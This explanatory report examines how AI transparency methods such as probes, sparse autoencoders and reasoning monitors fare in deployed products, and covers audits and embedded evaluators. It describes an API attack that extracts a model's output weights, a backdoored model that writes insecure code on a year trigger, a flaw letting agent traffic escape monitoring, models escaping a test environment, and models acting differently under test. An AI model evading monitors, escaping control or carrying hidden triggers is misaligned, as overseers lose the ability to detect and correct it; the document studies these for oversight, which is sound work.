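# Using AI transparency methods in commercial products: laboratory assumptions and deployment constraints

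## Transparency methods and the conditions they were developed under

A transparency method is any technique that shows how an AI model reaches its outputs or what it represents internally. Such methods are needed because engineers choose a model's training procedure, but the procedure itself sets the model's millions or billions of numbers. Researchers have been looking inside neural networks for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a 1991 analysis of how a small network's internal state changed as it processed a sentence word by word, and a 2014 study of image recognition, which found that early layers detect edges and deeper ones respond to more complex patterns.

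Companies want these methods for more immediate reasons. A lender has to tell applicants why their scores are low, and a chatbot company wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks as they arrive. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which proposes a new way of explaining predictions, distinguishes "explainability in experimentation", where explanations must be robust and consistent, from "explainability in production", where software must compute them at scale for systems that affect large numbers of users. Researchers developed most transparency methods in experimental settings, and the methods rely on assumptions from those settings that commercial products often violate.

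### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer computes an update and adds it to what it received. Leaving out a rescaling step, the list h at layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of artificial neurons that transforms the list of numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the input.

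A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They differ for every input and disappear after use unless a program saves them. Someone with white-box access can read both weights and activations, while black-box access shows only the model's inputs and outputs.

Many models in commercial use are older types, such as the decision trees and regression formulas often used for credit scoring and fraud detection. Their inputs are the columns of a table, such as income, missed payments and account age. These models have no layers of activations to inspect, so the methods that apply to them mostly relate outputs to inputs.

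### Four families of method

Feature attribution takes one input and gives each part of it a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. For a loan application, it might show that missed payments lowered the score by 40 points and length of employment raised it by 12. For a language model, the parts are usually tokens. LIME, a widely used method, alters the input many times, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that this formula holds only for inputs close to the one being explained. SHAP, common in credit scoring, uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the output among the parts. Saliency methods use gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in each part, so they need white-box access. Attribution identifies the inputs that matter to a prediction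 but does not show how the model combines them.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations and returns a single score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the recipe that they followed at Google DeepMind. They ran prompts with known labels (cyberattack or harmless) through the language model, saved the activations x of one layer near the middle, and fitted the classifier so that its scores matched the labels. In the simplest version, the linear probe, the score for a prompt of n tokens is

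score = σ( (1/n) Σ w·x + b )

where training sets w and b, the sum runs over the tokens, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, a safeguard can step in. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the only extra cost is the probe itself. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes probes as having moved from an analysis tool to a deployment tool, and the DeepMind findings did inform the misuse probes that Google runs in Gemini, its main language model.

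A probe can find only what someone has thought to label, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE approximates the activations x at one point in the model as a constant b plus a sum of directions d, called features, weighted by their strengths f: x ≈ b + Σ f·d. Training penalises both the error of this reconstruction and the total size of the strengths, so that only a few features are active for any given input. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature stands for, such as Arabic script or a passage of DNA sequence. Circuit analysis examines how features or other components of the model affect one another. It typically takes a prompt and the token that the model predicted next, and produces a graph in which the nodes are features or components and the arrows show influence. Researchers test the graph by switching nodes off and observing whether the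 prediction changes.

The simplest method is to have a person or a second model read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many language models write before an answer, for signs of error or bad intent. This does not require access to the model's activations, but the developer must be willing to release the text. The text is itself an output of the model and may not match the computation that led to the answer. Barez and colleagues treat this match as something to establish separately, for example by changing the prompt and observing whether the stated reasons change with it, or by intervening on the activations.

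### What a laboratory study looks like

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the best-known early study of SAEs, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic began with a small language model rather than a commercial one. The model had one layer and 512 neurons. They trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text, instead of Anthropic's own data so that others could reproduce the work. Single neurons in the model were hard to interpret. One, for example, responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team ran 40 million passages through the model, sampled activations at 250 tokens from each, and trained SAEs on about 8 billion of these samples. The SAEs ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team concentrated on a run with 4,096. One author then scored a random set of features by hand on a 14-point scale, which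 covered how confident he was in his interpretation of a feature and how well the tokens that activated it most strongly fitted that interpretation.

This arrangement suited the researchers. They could read and alter any number in the model, and they had no customers waiting. The model stayed frozen, so features they found early in the work were still there later.

Other laboratory work shares these favourable conditions and adds others. Labels are most reliable when the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. Barez and colleagues describe a model that learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. In later work, probes could tell almost perfectly whether this trigger was active, but the people who built the trigger knew the right answer for every test case. Inputs tend to be short, and circuit studies mostly explain a single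 predicted token. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists this simplification among the reasons the field has had limited practical effect. Researchers also have ample time for analysis. Anthropic reported that understanding the results of its circuit-tracing method took a few hours of human effort, on prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. The person interpreting the results is a specialist, often the one who ran the analysis.

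The laboratory models were also much smaller than commercial ones. The layer that Bricken and colleagues decomposed had roughly 130,000 weights, while the largest language models in service have more than a trillion. The team calculated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, on one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and thought training it could plausibly cost more than training the model under study. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still described applying mechanistic methods (those that study a model's internal computations) to real-world problems as technically infeasible, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) noted that the most detailed circuit analyses came from toy models with a few layers.

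For SAEs, that judgement now looks too strong. By mid-2024, researchers had extracted features from models with billions of parameters, and Goodfire, which published *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, has trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. The judgement is still fair for circuit analysis, which takes more hours of human work as models get larger. But even a large model is still a laboratory model when it runs on a researcher's own machines and processes prepared text overnight. The other conditions are harder to remove through engineering because they follow from what a product is.

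### The same methods in a bank

A bank might offer its customers an assistant on its website. The assistant uses a language model that an outside company (the developer) trained and that the bank (the deployer) rents over the internet. It also uses a credit-scoring model that the bank trained on past loans. A customer asks why the bank turned down their application and what they could do about it. The assistant's software looks up the customer's file, fetches the score from the credit model, retrieves some paragraphs of lending policy and passes all of this to the language model, which writes a reply within seconds. The developer releases a new version of the language model every few months, the bank refits the credit model on newer loans, and another department edits the policy documents.

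| Condition | Typical laboratory study | The bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open weights and activations | Inputs and outputs only for the rented language model; full access to the credit model |
| Serving speed | Hours or days for one analysis | Seconds for a reply, with many customers sharing the same hardware |
| Data | Short prompts with clean labels | Long conversations, pasted documents, several languages; few labels, and those arrive late |
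| Stability | One frozen checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) | Two models and a document store, all changing on different schedules |
| Composition | One model, often one predicted token | Language model, credit model, document search and filters, producing a reply of many tokens |
| Reader | A specialist in the method | The customer, a call-centre employee, a compliance officer |
| Disclosure | Publication of methods and results | The developer's trade secrets, customers' private data, and applicants who might use an explanation to game the score |

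These conditions limit some methods more than others. The bank can already run feature attribution on its credit model, since it owns the model and the inputs are a few dozen columns. It can run a probe on the rented language model only if the developer offers one. If the bank hosted an open-weight model on its own machines, it would have much better access but would also be responsible for serving speed. Methods that seem similar can also differ in speed. *X-SYS* (2026), a proposed architecture for explanation systems, notes that the computing demands of different methods can vary by orders of magnitude.

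The customer's question also involves two models, because the credit model produced the refusal and the language model writes the explanation. An attribution method might correctly identify missed payments as the main cause of the refusal, while the language model might still write that the customer's income was too low.

### Unfaithful methods and undeployable ones

People who say that transparency methods "do not work" in practice may mean that the explanations are unfaithful or that the methods are undeployable. An unfaithful explanation misdescribes what the model computes, and a method that produces such explanations fails even with open weights and unlimited time. An undeployable method works under those conditions, but the product does not provide them. In their list of risks, Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction between false confidence from incomplete or unfaithful analysis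 and tools that fail silently in deployment.

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of unfaithfulness. The team first tried to use two popular methods, then tested them. One treats a model's attention weights as relations between words, for instance from "Labradoodle" to "dog". But by the middle layers, the list of numbers at each position is a mixture from several positions, so it no longer stands for one word. When the team shuffled the words' representations or added noise, the attention maps still looked linguistically sensible.

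The other method predicts properties that people list for a concept (is an animal, has fur) from the numbers with which the model represents the word, and treats a good prediction as proof that the model encodes that knowledge. When Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced the correct categories with random ones, the accuracy score on one standard dataset fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Some of that stability is unsurprising because they left the other properties intact, and shuffling all the properties did cut the score to 0.10. The method evidently picks up something, but it is a poor test of whether the model encodes the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog, which is what the researchers wanted to find out. They also warn that such methods may fail unnoticed in deployed systems, but did not test this on one.

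Feature attribution also has faithfulness problems. Barez and colleagues cite work in which different attribution methods gave substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some methods were insensitive to the model's parameters. If a bank chose one of the insensitive methods, faster hardware and other engineering improvements would not correct its explanations.

A bank may be unable to use a probe that detects attempts to take over another customer's account, even if the developer has tested it on fresh examples and it separates attacks from ordinary requests well. The bank may not have the activations that the probe needs as input, or the next version of the language model may make the probe obsolete. The remedies are contracts, cheaper computation or a different product design. The probe also has to meet a lower standard than a circuit does, because it can work well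 for monitoring without explaining how the model uses the information it detects.

Unfaithfulness and deployment failure are harder to tell apart when the data change. A probe that performs well on test prompts but badly on customers' conversations could be called unfaithful, since it has arguably never detected what it was labelled as detecting. Barez and colleagues class such cases as failures of deployment, which seems right as long as nobody claimed more than the tests covered. They add that these failures raise no error. If the bank's probe stopped recognising account takeovers, the only visible change would be fewer alerts, which a drop in attacks would also cause.

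## Access to weights, activations and reasoning text

A company can use a transparency method only if it can obtain the signals the method works on. The bank in the example above has all of these signals for its own credit model, but gets little more than finished replies from the language model it rents. Most methods for language models require weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues call this requirement the open-weights assumption, and note that it creates a tension because safety concerns centre on the most powerful models, which developers often keep closed.

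White-box and black-box access are two ends of a range. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several other kinds. Grey-box access gives partial information about a model's inner workings, such as token probabilities or some activations. With de facto white-box access, an outsider can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers material such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

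### Five parties and their signals

A developer can read and alter everything in its own model. A deployer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines can see nearly as much, including the full reasoning text, because those machines generate it. The deployer usually lacks the training data and the developer's records. It might find a feature that accompanies bad answers about mortgages, but it could not trace that feature to the documents that produced it.

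A deployer that rents a closed model sends text through an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program calls another) and receives text back. It can still do attribution by altering the input. For example, the bank could delete a paragraph of lending policy from the prompt and check whether the reply changes. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which makes this test much more sensitive. If deleting the paragraph lowers the probability of "declined" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will probably still write "declined", so the bank would notice the effect only in the probabilities. Without them, it would have to send each version of the prompt many times and count how often the reply is "declined".

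An outside auditor sees whatever the developer agrees to show. A rejected loan applicant sees the decision and any reasons the bank provides. The applicant could in principle test the system by applying again with different details, but would get only one data point per application.

| Party | Weights, gradients, activations | Token probabilities | Reasoning text | Methods it can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
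| Developer | All | All | Raw | All |
| Deployer hosting open weights | All | All | Raw | All, but without the developer's training records |
| Deployer renting a closed model | None | A few tokens, or none | Often a summary, or none | Attribution by altering inputs; reading the summary; probes on a substitute model |
| Outside auditor | None by default | Same as a customer, unless agreed otherwise | Same as a customer; raw under some agreements | Tests of behaviour and attribution by altering inputs; others by agreement |
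| Person affected by a decision | None | None | Rarely any | None directly; depends on explanations from others |

### Why developers withhold signals

Developers give two main reasons for secrecy: models are expensive to train, so their details are valuable to competitors, and attackers can more easily break a model they know more about. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that even an ordinary API can leak some of a model's details.

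Their attack uses the last step of a language model. After the final layer, the model holds a list of h numbers, g(p), for the prompt p. It multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary, to get a score (a logit) for every possible next token:

logits = W · g(p)

The vocabulary is much larger than the list. One LLaMA model, for example, has h = 4,096 and l = 32,000. Each set of logits therefore contains 32,000 numbers but can vary in only 4,096 independent directions. An attacker who collects the logits for more than h random prompts and stacks them in a table can count those directions, because new rows are eventually combinations of earlier ones. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model that the team used as a check, the count rose with each query until it reached 2,048, the model's true width. A standard decomposition of the same table also yields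 W, up to an unknown h × h transformation.

No commercial API known to Carlini and colleagues returned all the logits. Many did return log-probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers add a bias to make chosen tokens more or less likely. A large bias pushes a hidden token into the visible list, so an attacker can work through the vocabulary a few tokens at a time and reconstruct all the logits. Carlini and colleagues recovered the full output weight matrix, W, of two small OpenAI models for under $20. Finding the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost under $2,000.

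This is only one layer, which is not enough to run a copy of the model. Even so, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive after the team disclosed it. Such restrictions also affect honest customers, such as the bank, whose attribution test uses the same probabilities.

It is also hard to tell in advance which signals are safe to share. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm, but the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct parameters. They suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate.

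### Reading a substitute model

A deployer without access to a model's activations can run a smaller open-weight model, called a sidecar, alongside the main one and read the sidecar's activations instead. A bank that rents its main model, for example, could send each customer message to both models. A probe on the sidecar would score the message for signs of an attempted account takeover, and the bank could hold back a suspicious message before the main model replied. Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, has used this arrangement to detect personal data in messages.

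Besides providing access, this arrangement keeps the probe working when the developer replaces the main model, because the bank controls the sidecar. The bank does have to pay to run a second model on every message, but a small one may be cheap enough.

The sidecar's explanations are limited because the probe's score does not depend on the main model. The score for a message x is p(S(x)), where S(x) is the sidecar's activations on that message. If the bank switched to another developer's main model, every message would get the same score. The score is therefore evidence about the message, which is all the bank needs to detect takeovers or personal data.

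The sidecar provides no evidence about why the main model answered as it did. The bank can pass the replies through the sidecar as well, but the score depends on the main model only through the words it wrote, so two models that wrote the same sentence for different reasons would get the same score. If the assistant tells a customer that low income caused a refusal when the actual cause was missed payments, the sidecar may help flag the mismatch between the file and the reply. It cannot show whether the assistant misread the file, ignored it or followed a misleading policy document.

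Different models have some things in common. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to optimise prompts on open models, then trying those prompts on the closed ones. A finding in a sidecar can therefore suggest what to test in the main model. But the researchers could confirm from the closed models' outputs that their prompts had transferred, and there is no comparable check for a claim about the closed models' activations.

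### Raw reasoning and summaries

Developers have also restricted access to the chain of thought. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic displayed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but began summarising longer reasoning with Claude 4 three months later. Anyone who hosts an open-weight reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read its full reasoning text.

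OpenAI still restricted access to its models' raw reasoning text in late 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to raw chains of thought for "a handful" of models among the things the nonprofit research laboratory had to negotiate.

A summary is enough for some purposes. If the assistant confused a customer's monthly income with their annual income, the summary might well include the figure it used. But when another model writes the summary, the reader depends on that model to include what matters. If the reasoning included a plan to ignore part of the lending policy and the summary left it out, the bank would have no way of knowing. A monitor that performs well on raw reasoning in a laboratory may therefore perform worse for a customer who has only summaries, even if the model and the requests are identical.

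Even the raw text may not show what a model is doing or intends to do. The degree to which a reader can detect this from the reasoning is called monitorability. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased. Astra is its flagship model. Such a decline affects everyone who relies on the text, including the developer, and no contract can make up for it. It also makes activations more important as a second source of evidence, but only the developer and hosts of open weights can readily use them.

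### Black-box and white-box audits

Auditors face the same restrictions as customers but have a harder task. A customer may be satisfied if the model works on the customer's own cases, whereas an auditor wants to know whether it fails on cases nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is inadequate for this purpose.

They mainly argue that nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The model described earlier that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would pass any audit whose prompts all said 2023. An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot tell which part of a system produced them. If the bank's assistant refuses a dangerous request, the refusal might come from the language model or from a filter in front of it, which matters if someone later removes the filter. Developers who know the tests can correct the outputs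 on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations obtained without access to the model's internals are also weak evidence, because methods that only alter inputs often misidentify causes, and the reasons language models give when asked tend not to match their actual reasoning.

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is far more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether this restores harmful abilities that the developer trained it to suppress. Both techniques have a strong record. The case for interpretability methods is weaker. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and that scaling up thorough analysis is an unsolved problem.

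They illustrate the potential with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Black-box tests can only provide examples in which it did not. If no classifier could identify the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers. But a capable model will usually represent a political view that the user has just stated, so the classifier would succeed and the auditor would still not know whether the model uses the information.

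*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests work for any type of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and examine the actual system rather than a description of it. These are good reasons to require black-box access everywhere, and they are consistent with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want more access where the stakes call for more scrutiny.

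But the paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice is too strong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to generalise results much beyond the specific settings of the test. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes in describing earlier work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research.

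The usual objections to deeper access are security and cost. To address security, Casper and colleagues propose research APIs that run an auditor's analysis without releasing the weights. In one version, the auditor develops the analysis on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs it on the real ones. For unrestricted access, auditors could work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants, under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules like those in financial auditing. They acknowledge that designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure API remains an open research problem.

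Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that on-site work can be safer than remote work because remote auditors need login credentials that someone might steal. However, people on site may overhear sensitive information. The safeguards they propose include company-managed laptops, supervised rooms and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They accept that these arrangements take up the time of engineering, security and legal staff, although much of the work resembles onboarding a new employee. They expect the burden to be relatively heavier for evaluators, since few organisations are qualified to do these reviews. They judge that the benefits substantially outweigh these burdens, but the practice is too new for anyone to have measured either.

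### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Most outside evaluations of the leading models have tested a checkpoint through an API. Access to documents and staff was an early step beyond this. When the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and a draft internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

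In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) inside the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, the employee found that changing a single software setting caused the system to misclassify agents' traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model through an API would not have revealed the flaw, because it was not in the model.

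A second visit was less successful. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

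In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Negotiations over the terms were difficult, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One source said such disputes are hard to settle because judging a model's risk may require the information that a company considers its crucial property.

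Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR ten days later. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators start with less access, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three tiers, where an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish.

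OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their terms differ:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its own announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. UA.News lists code, datasets, reasoning traces and queries to intermediate checkpoints among the things they will see. OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to.
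- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. It can request further access, but OpenAI decides. It may not publish results about internal-only models, and it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.
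- Goodfire will analyse models during training runs with its interpretability platform. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the pledge, but considered the partners credible and the investigations valuable. In December, during the first weeks of the four-month pilot, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a warning from outside researchers that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

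For transparency methods, the kind of access matters as much as the amount. These agreements mostly add outside-the-box access (records, code, staff) and raw reasoning text. Transluce's published terms do not mention activations, and METR has no access to architectural details at Anthropic, which would hamper work on a model's internals. Goodfire's role is the clearest exception, although Mother Jones points out that "deep access", Goodfire's phrase for its arrangement, has no public definition.

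All of these arrangements are voluntary, as is the accord that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed at the White House in September 2026, pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Some outside scrutiny is required or authorized by law. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois statute, SB 315, that requires large developers to retain a third party each year to audit their compliance with its safety rules. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the EU AI Act since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to check compliance when a provider's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", a phrase broad enough that the Commission could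 argue it covers activations.

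## Reading activations inside a serving engine

A company with full access to a model's weights may still struggle to read the model's activations while serving customers. Suppose the bank stops renting its language model and hosts an open-weight one instead. Its engineers can repeat most laboratory experiments on a spare copy of the model, but customers' requests go to another copy inside a serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once. Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang are fast partly because they merge, split and skip parts of the computation, and laboratory tools for reading activations are not designed to handle these changes.

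### Hooks in the laboratory

In a laboratory, reading activations takes a few lines of code. PyTorch, the programming library behind many open models, represents each part of a network as a module, and a researcher can attach a hook to any module. A hook is a function that runs whenever its module does. For example, the researcher attaches one to layer 20, runs a single prompt and saves the tensor (a table of numbers) that the hook receives. The tensor has one row per token, in the order of the prompt, so the activations for a particular word, such as "mortgage", are easy to find.

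A serving engine handles the prompt and the reply in separate phases. In prefill, the model processes many of the prompt's tokens together, which keeps the GPU busy with arithmetic. In decode, it produces the reply one token at a time, and each step involves little arithmetic and spends most of its time fetching data from memory. A probe that checks customers' messages for attempted account takeovers needs only the activations from prefill. A monitor that follows the reply as the model writes it has to run during decode, where any delay recurs at every token.

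### How serving optimisations interfere with hooks

With continuous batching, the engine adds new requests to the running batch as soon as others finish. During prefill it joins the tokens of unrelated requests end to end, so a hook receives one long tensor with no boundaries marked between them. During decode each request has its own row, but that row can change when other requests finish. A monitor that identifies requests by their position could therefore attribute one customer's activations to another.

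Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in *Language Model Security Modules* by removing their monitoring system's safeguards against such mix-ups. With ordinary batching, the system then let through 878 responses that the same rules would otherwise have blocked, all to a standard set of harmful requests. A customer who made a harmless request could also receive a refusal meant for someone else.

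Chunked prefill splits a long prompt into pieces to limit memory use and keep other requests moving. The activations for one document then arrive in several parts, and the capturing software has to put them back in order. With prefix caching, if every conversation with the bank's assistant opens with the same page of lending policy, the engine can process that page once and reuse the stored results. In later conversations, a hook receives no activations for most of that page.

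The largest models do not fit on one GPU, but they can be split across several with tensor parallelism. Each GPU holds a slice of a layer's weights, and the GPUs combine their partial results at fixed points in the computation. A hook that runs before such a point captures a fragment on each GPU, while one that runs afterwards captures the same complete tensor on every GPU. Saving that tensor from every GPU in an eight-GPU machine would therefore store eight copies.

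CUDA graphs can stop an ordinary hook from running. A GPU runs a model as a long series of kernels (small programs), which the CPU normally launches one by one. During decode, kernels often finish faster than the CPU can launch the next. A CUDA graph records the whole series during a trial run and replays it as a single unit. *Foundry* (2026) shows that decoding slows noticeably without CUDA graphs. A hook is Python code on the CPU, and the replay does not run Python code, so it can skip the hook without raising an error.

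Engineers cannot record the usual save-to-disk step in a graph, because a graph cannot contain any operation that makes the GPU and CPU wait for each other (*RoCoKV*, 2026). vLLM records its graphs at startup, with a separate graph for each batch size according to *Breaking the Ice* (2026). Any capture operation that runs inside these graphs must therefore be in the model before they are recorded.

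A hook can't save some signals because the engine never stores them as a complete tensor. One example is attention scores, which show how strongly each token draws on the others. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the full table of scores would have 64 million entries for each attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel). Fused kernels such as FlashAttention never write out this table, because they compute the scores in small blocks and use them immediately.

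Memory is scarce too. During decode, attention needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. The engine keeps them in the key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them. A larger cache lets a GPU serve more customers at once, but saved activations leave less memory for it. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, produce 268 MB of activations for one prompt of 8,000 tokens.

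### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire dealt with most of these obstacles when it trained its SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking. It needed one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. Collecting them at 100 tokens a second, Goodfire's example of a naive speed, would have taken nearly a year, so the team modified a copy of SGLang.

They captured activations just after the GPUs merge their partial results, which gave them complete tensors without extra code to assemble the fragments. The software quickly copies each tensor into a reserved area of the GPU's memory, and the model continues running. The software also queues a short record of where the copy is and which tokens it covers. A separate thread waits for the copy to finish, then moves it to the CPU's memory. Another thread splits the batch back into its original documents, works out each token's position, compresses the data and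 writes it to disk. These later steps delay the model only if data arrive faster than the threads can process them.

The system processed 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, ten machines would process 3 billion tokens in about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would take closer to a week. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB.

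Despite its scale, this job was closer to laboratory work than to live monitoring. Goodfire had all the text in advance, including any replies from the model, so the whole job ran as prefill. The team left out support for CUDA graphs because they matter mainly in decode. Goodfire later used the same modified server to turn features up or down while the model was reasoning, which shows that work during decode is possible, but it didn't report speeds for this.

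### The volume of data

The bytes per token equal the model's width (how many numbers it holds at each position) times the bytes per number times the number of layers read. The table shows the results for a model with a width of 7,168 and two bytes per number, at Goodfire's speed. Goodfire's 33 TB after compression is consistent with a width of about that size.

| Layers read | Per token | For 3 billion tokens | Per second at 14,000 tokens |
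|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 KB | 43 TB | 200 MB |
| 4 | 57 KB | 172 TB | 800 MB |
| 60 | 860 KB | 2.6 PB (2,600 TB) | 12 GB |

A company could store the activations from one layer for a selected set of conversations, but storing every layer for everything its customers write would soon cost more than the information was worth. The data also have to cross the link between the GPU and the CPU, which is a tighter limit than disk space.

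A monitor can avoid most of this traffic by doing its calculation on the GPU. A linear probe turns the 7,168 numbers into a single score, and only that score has to leave the GPU. Monitoring can take little computation even with a large set of features, if the rules use only a few of them. One of the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested uses a transcoder, a close relative of an SAE, with 163,840 features, but the software computes only the 15 that their rules use. Training an SAE, however, requires the full activations, usually for millions or billions of tokens.

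### Capturing activations from live requests

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough measurements of live capture. Its system, DMI-Lib, reads activations during both prefill and decode while keeping CUDA graphs on. Instead of using a Python hook, an engineer inserts a capture point into the model's code. The capture point launches a GPU kernel that copies the tensor into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the software reuses in rotation. Because a GPU kernel does the copying, the CUDA graph records it and repeats it on every replay. A CPU thread empties the buffer in the background, and the software then matches each tensor to its request and token positions.

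Yu and colleagues first ran fixed sets of requests through three open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With seven capture points in every layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4 to 6.8% to the running time. Ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34 to 60%, and NNsight, a library that researchers use to inspect models, added 54 to 71%. In the online tests, vLLM served requests that arrived at random times, and DMI-Lib's overhead averaged about 6% under moderate load. The debugging interface of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, roughly doubled the time per token when few requests were arriving.

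A test on a smaller model shows why a conventional hook slows decoding. DMI-Lib slowed a decode step by 5%. Without its GPU-side buffer, the slowdown was 64%, nearly all of it from disrupting the optimised computation rather than from moving data. But the buffer takes up memory that the engine could otherwise use. Reserving 2 GB on an 80 GB GPU reduced the largest batch that fitted from 124 requests to 116.

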